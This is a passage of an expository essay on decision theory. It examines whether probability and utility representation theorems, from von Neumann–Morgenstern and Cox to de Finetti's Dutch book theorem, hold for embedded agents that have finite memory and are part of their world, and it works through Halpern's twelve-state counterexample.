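# How well probability and utility representation theorems hold up for embedded agents

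## What the theorems derive and what makes an agent embedded

The usual model of a rational agent in decision theory, economics and statistics gives the agent credences and utilities. Its credences are degrees of belief between 0 and 1, one for each thing that might be true, and they obey the laws of probability. Its utilities are numbers for how much it values each possible outcome. The agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is.

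Over the last century, mathematicians and philosophers have tried to show that a rational agent must have beliefs and preferences that probabilities and utilities can describe, mainly by using representation theorems. A representation theorem shows that numbers of a given form, such as a probability and a utility, can describe any beliefs or preferences that meet certain axioms. The best-known ones come from Cox, de Finetti, Savage, and Jeffrey and Bolker. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, made of the same stuff as the rest of it, and smaller than the whole. People and robots are both embedded agents. Some of the theorems' assumptions fit such agents badly, but it is not obvious which ones or how much the misfit matters.

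### Axioms in, numbers out

According to Baccelli and Mongin (2016), representation theorems prove equivalences between relational statements, usually about preference, and numerical statements, usually about utility. In the simplest case, an agent can rank any two options on a finite list, and its rankings never form a cycle. The existence part of the theorem is that each option can then be given a number so that better options always get higher numbers. The uniqueness part concerns which other sets of numbers would work equally well. In this case, any set in the same order would, so three options could get 1, 2 and 3, or 1, 2 and 900.

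Numbers that only have to preserve the order of outcomes are useless for averaging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example. One fair coin toss leads to outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another leads to outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first toss looks better. Replacing the 5 with a 10 preserves the order, but the averages become 3 and 5, so the second toss now looks better. Expected utility makes sense only if the differences between the numbers are meaningful, and a ranking alone doesn't make them so.

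### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern got the gaps, in 1944, by enlarging the list of options. Besides plain outcomes the agent also ranks lotteries, which yield one outcome or another with stated probabilities. Write $A \preceq B$ for "the agent finds $B$ at least as good as $A$", and $\{pA, (1-p)C\}$ for the lottery that yields $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise. The axioms are these:

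1. Completeness: for any $A$ and $B$, either $A \preceq B$ or $B \preceq A$ (or both, in which case the agent is indifferent).
2. Transitivity: if $A \preceq B$ and $B \preceq C$, then $A \preceq C$.
3. Continuity: if $A \preceq B \preceq C$, then for some $p$ the agent is indifferent between $B$ and $\{pA, (1-p)C\}$.
4. Independence: if $A \preceq B$, then $\{pA, (1-p)C\} \preceq \{pB, (1-p)C\}$ for every $C$ and every $p$.

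An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a function $u$ from outcomes to numbers such that, for any lotteries $L$ and $M$,

$$L \preceq M \iff \sum_o L(o)\,u(o) \le \sum_o M(o)\,u(o),$$

where $L(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ in lottery $L$. The function is unique up to a choice of zero and unit: $au + b$, with $a$ positive, works whenever $u$ does, and nothing else works. Temperature is similar. Celsius and Fahrenheit disagree about where zero is and how big a degree is, but they agree about which of two gaps is larger.

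We can find $u$ from an agent's preferences between lotteries and sure outcomes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We are free to choose the zero and unit of $u$, so we can give Amsterdam utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1. We then offer a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until the traveller is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. Continuity implies that such a point exists. If the chance of Cardiff at that point is 3/4, Bangkok has utility $\tfrac14 \cdot 0 + \tfrac34 \cdot 1 = \tfrac34$.

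That one number determines choices the traveller has not yet faced. Suppose one option is a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam, and the other is a lottery with a 40% chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. By Independence, the traveller can replace Bangkok in the coin toss with the 3/4 lottery that is just as good. The coin toss then amounts to a 37.5% chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, which is worse than the 40% lottery. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, the expected utilities are 0.375 and 0.4, so they rank the options the same way. The ranking is also the same on a scale from 1 for Amsterdam to 5 for Cardiff, where Bangkok gets 4 and the two options get 2.5 and 2.6. The general proof replaces each prize in every lottery with an equally good mixture of the best and worst outcomes, so that lotteries differ only in their chance of the best one.

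People have objected to Continuity and Independence in particular. Continuity implies that you would accept a gamble that kills you with some small enough probability and otherwise wins you $10. Many people reject this, though they would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill. The French economist Maurice Allais gave a counterexample to Independence that is harder to dismiss. Suppose one of 100 tickets will be drawn, and you can choose between $2,400 whatever the ticket and a gamble that pays $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, $2,400 on tickets 35 to 100, and nothing on ticket 1. Many people take the sure money. Now suppose tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option. Many of the same people now choose the gamble, although both options changed in the same way. No utility function fits both choices, because the first requires $34\,u(2400)$ to be greater than $33\,u(2500) + u(0)$ and the second requires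 it to be smaller. A defender of Independence can reply that "nothing, when I could have had $2,400 for certain" is a different and worse outcome than plain nothing. This reply preserves the axiom but makes it much harder to show that anyone has violated it.

Even if the axioms are right, a larger limitation is that the theorem takes the probabilities in its lotteries as given. Von Neumann and Morgenstern read these as objective chances, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes. *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility* (Davidson and Suppes 1956) criticises the theory for using a quantitative notion of probability without tying it to observable behaviour. The theorem also assumes the laws of probability, through the rule that a lottery over lotteries is worth the same as the simple lottery one gets by multiplying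 out the chances. A mountaineer who wonders whether the weather will hold has only her own credences, and the theorem gives her no reason to make them obey the laws of probability.

Four derivations are meant to supply that reason. Richard Cox argued that if a system grades plausibility with real numbers, respects logic, and makes the plausibility of a compound statement depend in a regular way on that of its parts, then its grades can be rescaled into probabilities. Bruno de Finetti showed that an agent whose betting prices break the laws of probability will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Leonard Savage derived both a probability and a utility from preferences among acts, which he treated as functions from states of the world to outcomes. Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker started from preferences among propositions, with no division into acts,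 states and outcomes, and derived a probability and a version of utility that Jeffrey called desirability.

### Axioms of rationality and axioms of convenience

Suppes (1960), in *Some Open Problems in the Foundations of Subjective Probability*, distinguished two kinds of axiom in these proofs: "pure axioms of rationality", which he thought hold anywhere and at any time, and structural axioms, which postulate some special feature of the environment or the decision-maker. His main example of a structural axiom is Savage's assumption that the agent can divide the possible states of the world as finely as it pleases, so that for any positive number, some event has a smaller probability. This requires infinitely many states. Suppes pointed out that the requirement has nothing to do with making a rational decision, and he counted it as a limit on where the theory applies.

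Suppes also had a test for whether an axiom is pure. An axiom passes if, whenever it holds for a collection of options, it still holds after you remove any of them. Transitivity passes because removing options cannot create a cycle. Continuity fails because it no longer holds if you remove the only lottery that matches Bangkok.

In 2017, the researcher Abram Demski sorted the axioms differently, into three tiers according to how good a reason an agent has to obey them. The top tier contains axioms whose violation leaves the agent worse off by its own standards. Transitivity belongs here because an agent with circular preferences is open to a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to it, that leaves it with less than it began with. The middle tier contains principles that seem intuitively compelling but have no comparable penalty for violating them. Demski put Independence there,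 though he suspected that someone could find such a penalty. The bottom tier contains structural axioms, which have little justification beyond being required for the proof. Demski put Continuity and Completeness there, though he placed Completeness in the middle tier when discussing Jeffrey's theory.

Completeness passes Suppes's test, but it is far from obvious that rationality requires it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, an agent with complete preferences must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Many philosophers hold that rationality constrains the judgements an agent has but doesn't require it to have a judgement about everything. A common fallback, which goes back to Jeffrey, is to require only that the gaps could be filled without breaking the other axioms.

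In his follow-up, *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, Demski applied his own sorting of the axioms, and by his account his predictions about which ones he could justify were only partly right. From the assumption that nobody can trade the agent into certain regret, he derived transitivity, the probability laws and a Jeffrey-style expected-utility rule, though only by allowing probabilities and utilities to be infinitely small or infinitely large. He built Completeness in by requiring the agent always to pick at least one of the options offered, on the ground that an agent has to make a choice. This is reasonable if preference just means choice. But most philosophers think preference is a judgement that explains choice, and on that view an agent can pick an option without having ranked it, so Completeness is still an assumption.

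### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an informal survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the standard account of embedded agents. It starts by contrasting two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he observes only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing instead, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy is inside the game, with no screen or controller between her and her environment.

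Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic. The formal model of a dualistic agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized learning agent. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI as a "Cartesian dualist" that takes itself to be acting on its environment from outside. Embedded agents have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and consist of parts similar to the environment's. Demski and Garrabrant warn that these complications are intertwined. For assessing the theorems, it is more useful to group them slightly differently, by the assumption that each makes harder to satisfy.

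One feature of an embedded agent is that its choices are among the facts it has beliefs about. Which action Emmy takes is "just another fact about the environment", so if she has credences about her environment in general, she will have some about what she will do. A credence about one's own choice, held while choosing, is an act credence. Savage's theory doesn't allow act credences because, as *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* points out, "I choose this act" is never one of his states of the world. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory does allow them, so it is subject to any problems they cause.

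Beliefs can also affect what they are about. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone drawing a map of a road that is still being built, where the builders will look at the map and deliberately build the road differently. No map the person draws can be accurate. Similarly, an agent may be unable to form an accurate credence in a proposition whose truth depends on that credence.

Reasoning also takes time and memory. In their usual form, the theorems describe a logically omniscient agent, one that is certain of every logical truth and sees every consequence of its beliefs. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, calls the assumption of unbounded computation a serious drawback of the whole classical picture, because exact updating is very computationally demanding and the space of possible futures is exponentially large.

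Finally, the world is larger than any model the agent can hold. To model her world in every detail, Emmy would have to model herself in every detail, and that model alone would be as big as she is. So realizability, the assumption that the true world is among the hypotheses to which she gives positive probability, may well fail for her. This problem is separate from the shortage of time and memory, and an agent can have either one without the other. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent might know the true physics and initial conditions of its universe, which could be quite short to write down, and still be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. An agent with unlimited time gains little from it if the true world is not among its hypotheses.

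### Valid proofs and the agents they apply to

None of this refutes the theorems. Each is a conditional claim that if the axioms hold, then numbers of a certain form exist. Nothing we discover about Emmy can make a sound proof unsound. (Whether every proof was sound as first published is a separate question, and Cox's in particular has been disputed.) But we might discover that she violates the axioms, and then the theorem gives no reason to think that she has a probability and a utility, though she might have them anyway.

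Whether an agent satisfies a theorem's axioms is also a separate question from whether it ought to. Suppose one agent has circular preferences, and another has limited memory and so can distinguish only finitely many states of the world. Savage's theorem applies to neither. There is a decent case that the first agent has made a mistake and should change its preferences, but no case that the second should change its memory. So to show that embedded agents must maximize expected utility, an argument needs a valid proof and a reason why the agent ought to satisfy the rationality axioms. The structural axioms must also be true of the agent, unless the argument can do without them.

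Even an agent that satisfies every axiom may not internally represent the probabilities and utilities derived from its preferences. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, examine the use of these theorems to characterize an agent's beliefs and utilities and to justify the norms that govern them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* concede that an agent's preferences could fit Savage's axioms while having little to do with its actual beliefs and desires, and that a different formula might match its psychology better. The notes still favour reading the probability and utility as the agent's real beliefs and desires, arguing that this best explains why it has those preferences. This claim about explanation is plausible for people up to a point, but the theorem does not prove it.

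The representation may also leave open what the agent should do. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* distinguishes a framework, a way of encoding beliefs and preferences, from a rule for picking an act. The Jeffrey–Bolker framework is compatible with both evidential decision theory, in which the agent picks the act it would be most pleased to learn it had performed, and causal decision theory, in which the agent judges acts only by what they would bring about.

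## Deriving probability from the form of belief: Cox's theorem

Richard Cox's derivation assumes the least of the four about what the agent wants or does. It uses only grades of plausibility and the relations between them, with no bets, preferences or choices. Cox, an American physicist, published it in 1946, and people still rely on his conclusion that sensible grades can be rescaled into probabilities. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on how courts weigh evidence, uses this conclusion to turn plausibilities into probabilities if they meet "basic coherence requirements". But a correct proof needs more than basic coherence, and the extra requirements are the hardest for a finite agent to meet.

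### From "and" to multiplication

Write $\text{Bel}(V \mid U)$ for the plausibility of $V$ given $U$, expressed as a real number. Cox's two main assumptions are that there are functions $S$ and $F$ such that

$$\text{Bel}(\text{not-}V \mid U) = S\big(\text{Bel}(V \mid U)\big),$$

$$\text{Bel}(V \text{ and } V' \mid U) = F\big(\text{Bel}(V' \mid V \text{ and } U),\ \text{Bel}(V \mid U)\big).$$

Probabilities satisfy both, with $S(x) = 1 - x$ and $F(x, y) = xy$. Cox assumed only that some such functions exist and are smooth, not that they have these forms.

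Suppose $V$ is "it will rain" and $V'$ is "the match will be cancelled". To judge whether both will happen, you need to know how plausible rain is and how plausible a cancellation is if it rains, but not how plausible a cancellation is if it stays dry. *Constructing a logic of plausible inference* (Van Horn, 2003), a tutorial on the theorem, explains why the plausibilities of the two statements taken separately are not enough. On a single coin toss, "heads" and "tails" are equally plausible, so "heads and tails" would have to be as plausible as "heads and heads", though only the former is impossible. Van Horn admits having no compelling argument against functions with further inputs, and chooses Cox's version because it is the simplest that works.

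The next step uses the fact that it doesn't matter how we bracket a string of "and"s. Take three statements $A$, $B$ and $C$, and let $x$ be the plausibility of $A$ given $B$ and $C$, $y$ that of $B$ given $C$, and $z$ that of $C$. One way to grade "$A$ and $B$ and $C$" is to combine $B$ with $C$, which gives $F(y, z)$, and then bring in $A$. Another is to combine $A$ with $B$ on the assumption that $C$ is true, which gives $F(x, y)$, and then bring in $C$. Both are grades of the same statement, so

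$$F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z).$$

Functions that satisfy this equation are called associative, and multiplication is one of them. By a theorem of the mathematician János Aczél, every other continuous and strictly increasing one is multiplication in disguise. If $F$ has those properties and the equation holds for all $x$, $y$ and $z$ in an interval, then some increasing function $g$ turns $F$ into addition: $g(F(x, y)) = g(x) + g(y)$. Setting $w(x) = e^{g(x)}$ turns the addition into multiplication. Once we rescale every grade with $w$, we have the product rule:

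$$w(A \text{ and } B) = w(A \text{ given } B) \times w(B).$$

Certainty gets the value 1 on this scale, because adding a tautology to $A$ must leave the grade of $A$ unchanged.

Negation still has to be brought into line. Imagine an agent that gives heads a grade of 1/4 and two heads in a row 1/16. The product rule holds, but heads and tails add up to only 1/2. Taking the square root of every grade fixes this and preserves the product rule. In general, Van Horn finds the grade at which a statement and its negation are equally plausible, and raises every grade to whatever power sends that one to 1/2. He then works out the plausibility of "$B$ and not-$A$" in two ways, which gives a second equation:

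$$y\,S(x/y) = S(x)\,S\big(S(y)/S(x)\big).$$

Negating a statement twice must also restore its original grade, so $S(S(x)) = x$. The only function that satisfies both equations and maps 1/2 to itself is $S(x) = 1 - x$, so the rescaled grades obey the laws of probability.

The theorem depends on $F$ being strictly increasing. Without this requirement, $F(x, y)$ could be the smaller of $x$ and $y$, making an "and" statement exactly as plausible as its least plausible part. This function is also associative, but no rescaling turns it into multiplication. *The Geometry of Knowing* (2026) uses it in a set of Cox-style axioms and arrives at possibility theory, a rival to probability in which "$A$ or $B$" is exactly as plausible as the more plausible of the two. Van Horn reports that many people find strictness intuitive and that others reject it.

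### Halpern's twelve points

This proof has a gap. Bracketing shows that the equation holds for values of $x$, $y$ and $z$ that occur together as the plausibilities of three statements in one chain, but Aczél's theorem requires it to hold for every combination of values in an interval. An agent that considers finitely many statements has only finitely many chains, so most combinations never occur.

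Halpern (1999) showed in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* that this gap makes the simple version of the theorem false. He described an agent that thinks the world is in one of twelve states and gives each state a weight. We can sort the states into four groups of three. The table shows the weights, along with the agent's grades for a group's first state and for its first two states together.

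| Group | Weights | First, given first two | First two, given all three | First, given all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 8 (× 10⁴) | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 8 (× 10⁸) | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 14 (× 10¹⁸) | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

Almost every grade is an ordinary probability, a ratio of weights. The exception is in the bottom row, where δ is a tiny positive number. When the agent's information leaves all three states of group 4 open, the agent treats their weights as 3 − δ, 2 + δ and 14 (× 10¹⁸). When its information rules out any of the three, the agent uses the original weights.

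In each row, $F$ must combine the first two grades to give the third. We can test the associativity equation with $x = 3/5$, $y = 5/11$ and $z = 11/19$. On the left-hand side, $F(5/11, 11/19) = 5/19$ by group 2, and $F(3/5, 5/19) = (3-\delta)/19$ by group 4. On the right-hand side, $F(3/5, 5/11) = 3/11$ by group 1, and $F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19$ by group 3. The two sides differ, so $F$ is not associative. Since multiplication is associative, no rescaling can turn this $F$ into multiplication, and the agent's grades are not probabilities on any scale.

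The agent still meets Cox's two assumptions, because 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 never occur together in one chain. Halpern proved that some infinitely differentiable $F$ fits all of its grades and is strictly increasing wherever neither input is zero. For negation, $S(x) = 1 - x$ works. The agent's grades add up like probabilities in any single state of information, and go wrong only in how they change when it learns something. If it has narrowed the world down to group 4 and then rules out the third state, its grade for the first state should go from $(3-\delta)/19$ to $(3-\delta)/5$, but it goes to 3/5.

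Many statements of the theorem still omit this case. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) lists three assumptions, all of which Halpern's agent satisfies: degrees of belief are real numbers, they reduce to classical logic when everything is certain, and equivalent lines of reasoning give the same result.

### Filling in the missing values

The logician Jeff Paris had already published a rigorous proof in 1994, with an extra assumption that closes the gap. For any three numbers between 0 and 1, the agent must have a chain of statements whose plausibilities come as close to those numbers as we like. The combinations that occur are then dense, so continuity extends the equation to the rest. But no finite set of statements can satisfy this assumption. Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, point out that Paris's version doesn't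 even apply to rolling a pair of dice.

Halpern may not have refuted Cox himself, however. In 1998, responding to an earlier version of Halpern's paper, Paul Snow pointed out that Cox had explicitly assumed in 1946 that the associativity equation holds for all values. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern conceded this and called his earlier claim to the contrary a "glaring inaccuracy", but argued that the assumption made Cox's theorem less convincing. Associativity for all values, together with smoothness, already implies that $F$ is multiplication on some scale, without the assumption about "and". The equation for $S$ also has to hold for all values, and Halpern found it hard to see why anyone would accept that as a starting point. I think Halpern is right on the substance. We accept the associativity equation because of the bracketing argument, which gives no reason to extend it to combinations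 of values that never arise.

Halpern also described two ways to get the missing values without giving up on finite problems. An agent could add irrelevant statements to its problem, such as the results of endless tosses of a fair coin, until every combination of values occurs. Or it could use the same $F$ and $S$ for every finite problem it might face, so that a combination missing from one problem occurs in another. The theorem holds either way, but the agent needs grades for statements it may never have had reason to consider.

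Terenin and Draper make this kind of extension an axiom. If an agent's grades for some set of events meet the other axioms, they must still meet them when the agent imagines the same set-up repeated independently. This rules out Halpern's agent, because it can now take 3/5 from one imagined copy of its twelve states, 5/11 from another and 11/19 from a third, so the three values occur together and the equation has to hold for them. Repetition also produces infinitely many new values. A six on one roll of a die has probability 1/6, sixes on two rolls 1/36, sixes on three rolls 1/216, and so on toward zero. Terenin and Draper acknowledge that their axiom is even more powerful than Paris's and that it works by forcing finite sets to behave like infinite ones.

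Knuth and Skilling (2010), in *Foundations of Inference*, start from "or" rather than "and", and assume neither continuity nor anything about negation. They begin with mutually exclusive statements of equal plausibility, and give $n$ of them joined by "or" the value $n$. They then place other statements on this scale by comparison. If three statements of a new type are together exactly as plausible as five of the old type, each new one gets the value 5/3. This yields addition, and a similar argument about chains of implication yields the product rule. Every set in the proof is finite, but Knuth and Skilling allow "arbitrarily many atoms of arbitrarily many types", where atoms are the basic exclusive statements. This unlimited supply of atoms serves the same purpose as Paris's assumption. The grades of Halpern's agent already add correctly in each state of information and are associative along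 every chain the agent has, so they can be ruled out only by enlarging the problem or by placing requirements on values the agent never uses.

Dupré and Tipler, in *The Cox Theorem Unknowns and Plausible Value*, avoid associativity altogether. Their agent estimates quantities as well as grading statements, and the plausibility of a statement $A$ is its estimate of a quantity $I_A$ that equals 1 if $A$ is true and 0 if it is false. They assume that multiplying a quantity by a constant multiplies the estimate by the same constant, as when we convert pounds to ounces. They also assume that, for a fixed $A$, the estimate of $X \times I_A$ depends only on the estimate of $X$ given $A$. To find out how, let $X$ be a known number $r$. The estimate of $r \times I_A$ is $r$ times the plausibility of $A$, so for any $X$ the rule must be

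$$\text{estimate of } (X \times I_A) = (\text{estimate of } X \text{ given } A) \times (\text{plausibility of } A).$$

Setting $X = I_B$ gives the product rule. This proof is much shorter than Cox's and works for a finite set of statements, but it requires infinitely many quantities, because the agent needs an estimate of $r \times I_A$ for every real number $r$. It also depends mainly on the scaling assumption, which is stronger than anything Cox originally assumed about grades, where a higher grade simply meant greater plausibility.

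### What a finite agent can satisfy

Van Horn defends assumptions like Paris's on the ground that a logic should be universal, just as a rule for "and" should apply to more than dice. He adds that a finite set of statements can still need infinitely many grades of plausibility, because an agent's grades depend on its information. Suppose a point lies somewhere on the edge of a right-angled triangle. The plausibility that it lies on the vertical side varies smoothly with the triangle's height and width, so this one statement can require infinitely many grades.

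This is a good reply for an idealized reasoner, but an embedded agent has finite memory. If it can be in only finitely many internal states, it can hold only finitely many different bodies of information about the triangle. Van Horn himself notes that if there are finitely many possible states of information, the set of grades is also finite.

A finite set of grades conflicts with the requirement that $F$ be strictly increasing. Suppose the smallest grade above zero is 0.01, and the agent gives that grade to a meteor strike tonight. It then considers the strike together with an unrelated coin landing heads. Strictness requires this combination to be less plausible than the strike alone but more plausible than something impossible, and there is no grade between 0 and 0.01. The agent has to violate strictness or refuse to consider the combination.

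Rounding causes trouble with larger numbers too. An agent that multiplies grades and rounds each result to one decimal place can reach two different grades for the same statement, which the bracketing argument was supposed to exclude. For example, with grades of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the agent gets 0.6 and then 0.4 if it starts with the first two, but 0.4 and then 0.3 if it starts with the last two. The exact answer is 0.336.

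It seems fair to require that a finite agent's rule for assigning grades stay consistent over endless imagined repetitions, even though it is false that the agent itself grades them all. We judge a pocket calculator by the arithmetic it approximates, although it can't hold most numbers, and an agent that can think about one roll of a die has no principled reason to use a different rule for two. The repetitions are harder to make sense of when the events include the agent's own reasoning. Terenin and Draper's axiom treats the repetitions as independent, but a deterministic agent that started from the same point would reason the same way again.

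So Cox's theorem can offer a finite agent at most a rule to approximate. It would help to know that any agent that meets Cox's assumptions on a finite set of statements has grades close to probabilities. Halpern conjectured something like this, but added that it wasn't clear how to define "close". The repairs above don't settle the conjecture, because they all prove that grades match probabilities exactly, from assumptions that a finite agent can meet only roughly.

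The assumption that every statement has a single real number as its grade is also problematic, because it implies that the agent can compare any two statements for plausibility, much as Completeness implies that it can compare any two options. Glenn Shafer, who developed the theory of belief functions, preferred two numbers, one for how far the evidence supports a statement and one for how far it supports the negation. Someone who knows nothing about whether there is life near Sirius can then set both to zero. Van Horn defends the single number partly because it is simpler and fits the usual rule of maximizing expected utility, but this practical advantage doesn't show that other methods are irrational. Snow (1999) complained in a mailing-list message, *counterexample to cox*, that later writers had misread Cox as making single probabilities obligatory.

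The number of propositions makes the assumption even more demanding. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so an agent can form $2^{1024}$ different propositions about them. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so the agent cannot store a grade for each one. It could store 1,024 numbers and add them up as needed, but then it would already be using the probability laws that the theorem was meant to justify. The assumption that equivalent statements get equal grades also requires the agent to recognize which statements are equivalent.

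The philosopher Mark Colyvan raised a different objection, about the logic that Cox assumed. In *The philosophical significance of Cox's theorem* (2004), he argues that the theorem doesn't show probability to be the only coherent way to represent uncertainty. As Terenin and Draper summarize the objection, the theorem needs the law of excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or false. For example, the step $S(S(x)) = x$ relies on "not not-$A$" being equivalent to $A$, which doesn't hold in intuitionistic logic, where excluded middle is dropped. Vague statements are another difficulty. If Jim is five feet eleven, "Jim is tall" may be neither clearly true nor clearly false. Van Horn's solution is to reason about a more precise statement, such as "Mary said that Jim is tall". This often works, and being part of the world doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to abandon classical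 logic. But an agent much smaller than its world has to describe that world in coarse categories, many of which will be vague.

### No penalty for breaking the rules

*Not Bayes*, a chapter critical of Bayesian accounts of evidence, argues that attempts to vindicate probability, including Cox's, are circular. In one sense every valid proof is circular, since its premises must contain its conclusion, but the complaint has more force against some versions of the theorem than others. A proof that derives multiplication from such a modest assumption about "and", when the agent has enough statements, is much more informative than one that assumes $F$ is smooth and associative everywhere.

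Even a perfect version of the proof would not show what happens to an agent that breaks the rules. Halpern's agent ranks statements just as ordinary probabilities would, except that it breaks some ties, and δ can be as small as we like. Cox's argument identifies no harm to this agent, because the argument doesn't connect the agent's grades with its actions or the accuracy of its beliefs. In Demski's sorting of the axioms, Cox's assumptions belong at best in the middle tier, with principles that seem compelling but have no known penalty for violating them.

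Knuth and Skilling see this as a strength. They call it a tactical error to support an argument from symmetry with a weaker one about betting, because sceptics will attack the weaker one. That may be good advice for persuading someone who already finds the symmetries compelling. But a finite agent will break the rules somewhere, and to decide how much time and memory to use on reducing its violations, it needs to know how much harm they do. Cox's argument gives it no way to tell a harmless rounding error from a disastrous one.

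## Deriving probability from sure loss and inaccuracy: de Finetti's theorem

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, treated credences as prices for bets. Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. In 1931 he proved that incoherent prices always expose an agent to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, and that coherent prices never do. The English philosopher Frank Ramsey had already made the connection in 1926, but only in passing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. The theorem is sound, but it is much harder to show that a loss on imaginary bets reveals a fault in the agent's beliefs, especially when the agent and its bets are part of the world that determines who wins.

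### Naming a price without knowing the side

The agent names a price for a bet that pays $1 if some statement is true and nothing otherwise. In Terenin and Draper's description, an opponent can then use that price either to buy the bet from the agent or to make the agent buy it. This is like sharing a cake by having one child cut and the other choose. The opponent will sell if the price is too high and buy if it is too low.

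De Finetti imagined the agent as a bookmaker. In a passage translated in *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions* (Maggis, 2023), he concedes that the terms of a single bet may reflect someone's love or fear of risk more than their confidence. But a bookmaker who has to accept any bet in either direction can avoid a sure loss only if the odds they set obey the laws of probability.

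Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.6 that it won't, and sets its prices to match. The opponent sells it both bets for a total of $1.20. Exactly one of them pays $1, so the agent loses $0.20 whether or not it rains. If both prices were $0.40, the opponent would buy both bets for $0.80 and collect $1, and the agent would again lose $0.20. The agent avoids a sure loss only if the two prices add up to $1.

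The same method works for "or". If two statements $A$ and $B$ can't both be true, and the agent's price for "$A$ or $B$" is lower than the sum of its prices for $A$ and $B$, the opponent sells the agent a bet on $A$ and a bet on $B$, and buys a bet on "$A$ or $B$" from it. The payouts cancel in every case, and the agent loses the difference in price.

For conditional credences, the bets have to be ones that the two sides call off, returning the money, if the condition turns out to be false. Bets of this kind catch the agent in Halpern's counterexample to Cox's theorem. Suppose that agent knows that the world is in one of the three states of group 4. The opponent makes three trades with it:

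- sells it a $1 bet on the first state for $3/5, called off if the third state is the true one;
- sells it a bet that pays $3/5 if either of the first two states is true, for $3/19;
- buys from it a $1 bet on the first state for $(3 − δ)/19.

Each price matches the agent's grades, and the agent loses δ/19 of a dollar whichever state is true. So the betting argument, unlike Cox's, can measure how bad a violation is. For a given size of bet, a tiny inconsistency causes only a tiny loss.

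### Why coherent prices are safe and others are not

Suppose the agent names prices $p_1, \dots, p_n$ for $1 bets on $n$ statements. Let $w_i$ be 1 if statement $i$ is true and 0 if it is false, and let $s_i$ be the number of bets on it that the opponent sells to the agent, with a negative number for bets the opponent buys. The agent's net gain is

$$\sum_i s_i\,(w_i - p_i).$$

A Dutch book is a choice of $s_1, \dots, s_n$ that makes the agent lose at least some fixed positive amount in every possible case. De Finetti's theorem, in the form Maggis proves, is that there is no Dutch book if and only if some finitely additive probability agrees with all the agent's prices. "Finitely additive" means that probabilities of mutually exclusive statements add up when there are finitely many of them, but not necessarily when there are infinitely many.

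Coherent prices protect an agent from sure loss, and the proof is easy. If a probability agrees with the prices, the agent's expected gain on each bet, calculated with that probability, is zero. The expected gain on any finite set of bets is therefore also zero, which would be impossible if the set lost money in every case. John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman independently published proofs of this half of the theorem in 1955. The argument for coherence depends on it, because an agent would have no reason to adopt coherent prices if they were just as exploitable as incoherent ones.

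The other half is easiest to see in a picture. Plot the price of the rain bet on one axis and the price of the no-rain bet on the other. The two possible cases are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent prices lie on the straight line between them. The agent's prices, (0.6, 0.6), lie off this line. In general, the coherent prices are the weighted averages of the possible cases. If the agent's prices are not among them, we can draw a line (or a plane, when there are more bets) that separates the agent's prices from every possible case. The direction at right angles to this separating line or plane gives the quantity of each bet in a Dutch book. Here that direction is (1, 1), so the opponent sells one of each bet. *Probabilism for Stochastic Theories* (2018) credits this geometric insight to de Finetti.

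De Finetti's theorem suits a finite agent better than Cox's because it doesn't require infinitely many statements. It applies even to an agent that has priced only two bets. If that agent then considers a third, coherence usually allows a range of prices. For example, an agent that prices rain at $0.60 can give "rain and wind" any price from $0 to $0.60. *Constructive Probability* (Albanese, 2026) points out that when there are finitely many cases, an algorithm can check a set of prices and construct a Dutch book if there is one. But the number of cases can double with every statement added, so a small agent may be unable to run the check.

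De Finetti's condition is also quite weak. It allows an agent to give away a bet on something that might happen, because the loss isn't certain. Albanese uses a stricter condition from finance, which rules out any set of bets on which the agent might lose and cannot gain. Prices that meet it must match a probability that is positive in every possible state of the world. So an agent that gives the true state probability zero can meet de Finetti's condition but not the stricter one.

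### Inaccuracy instead of money

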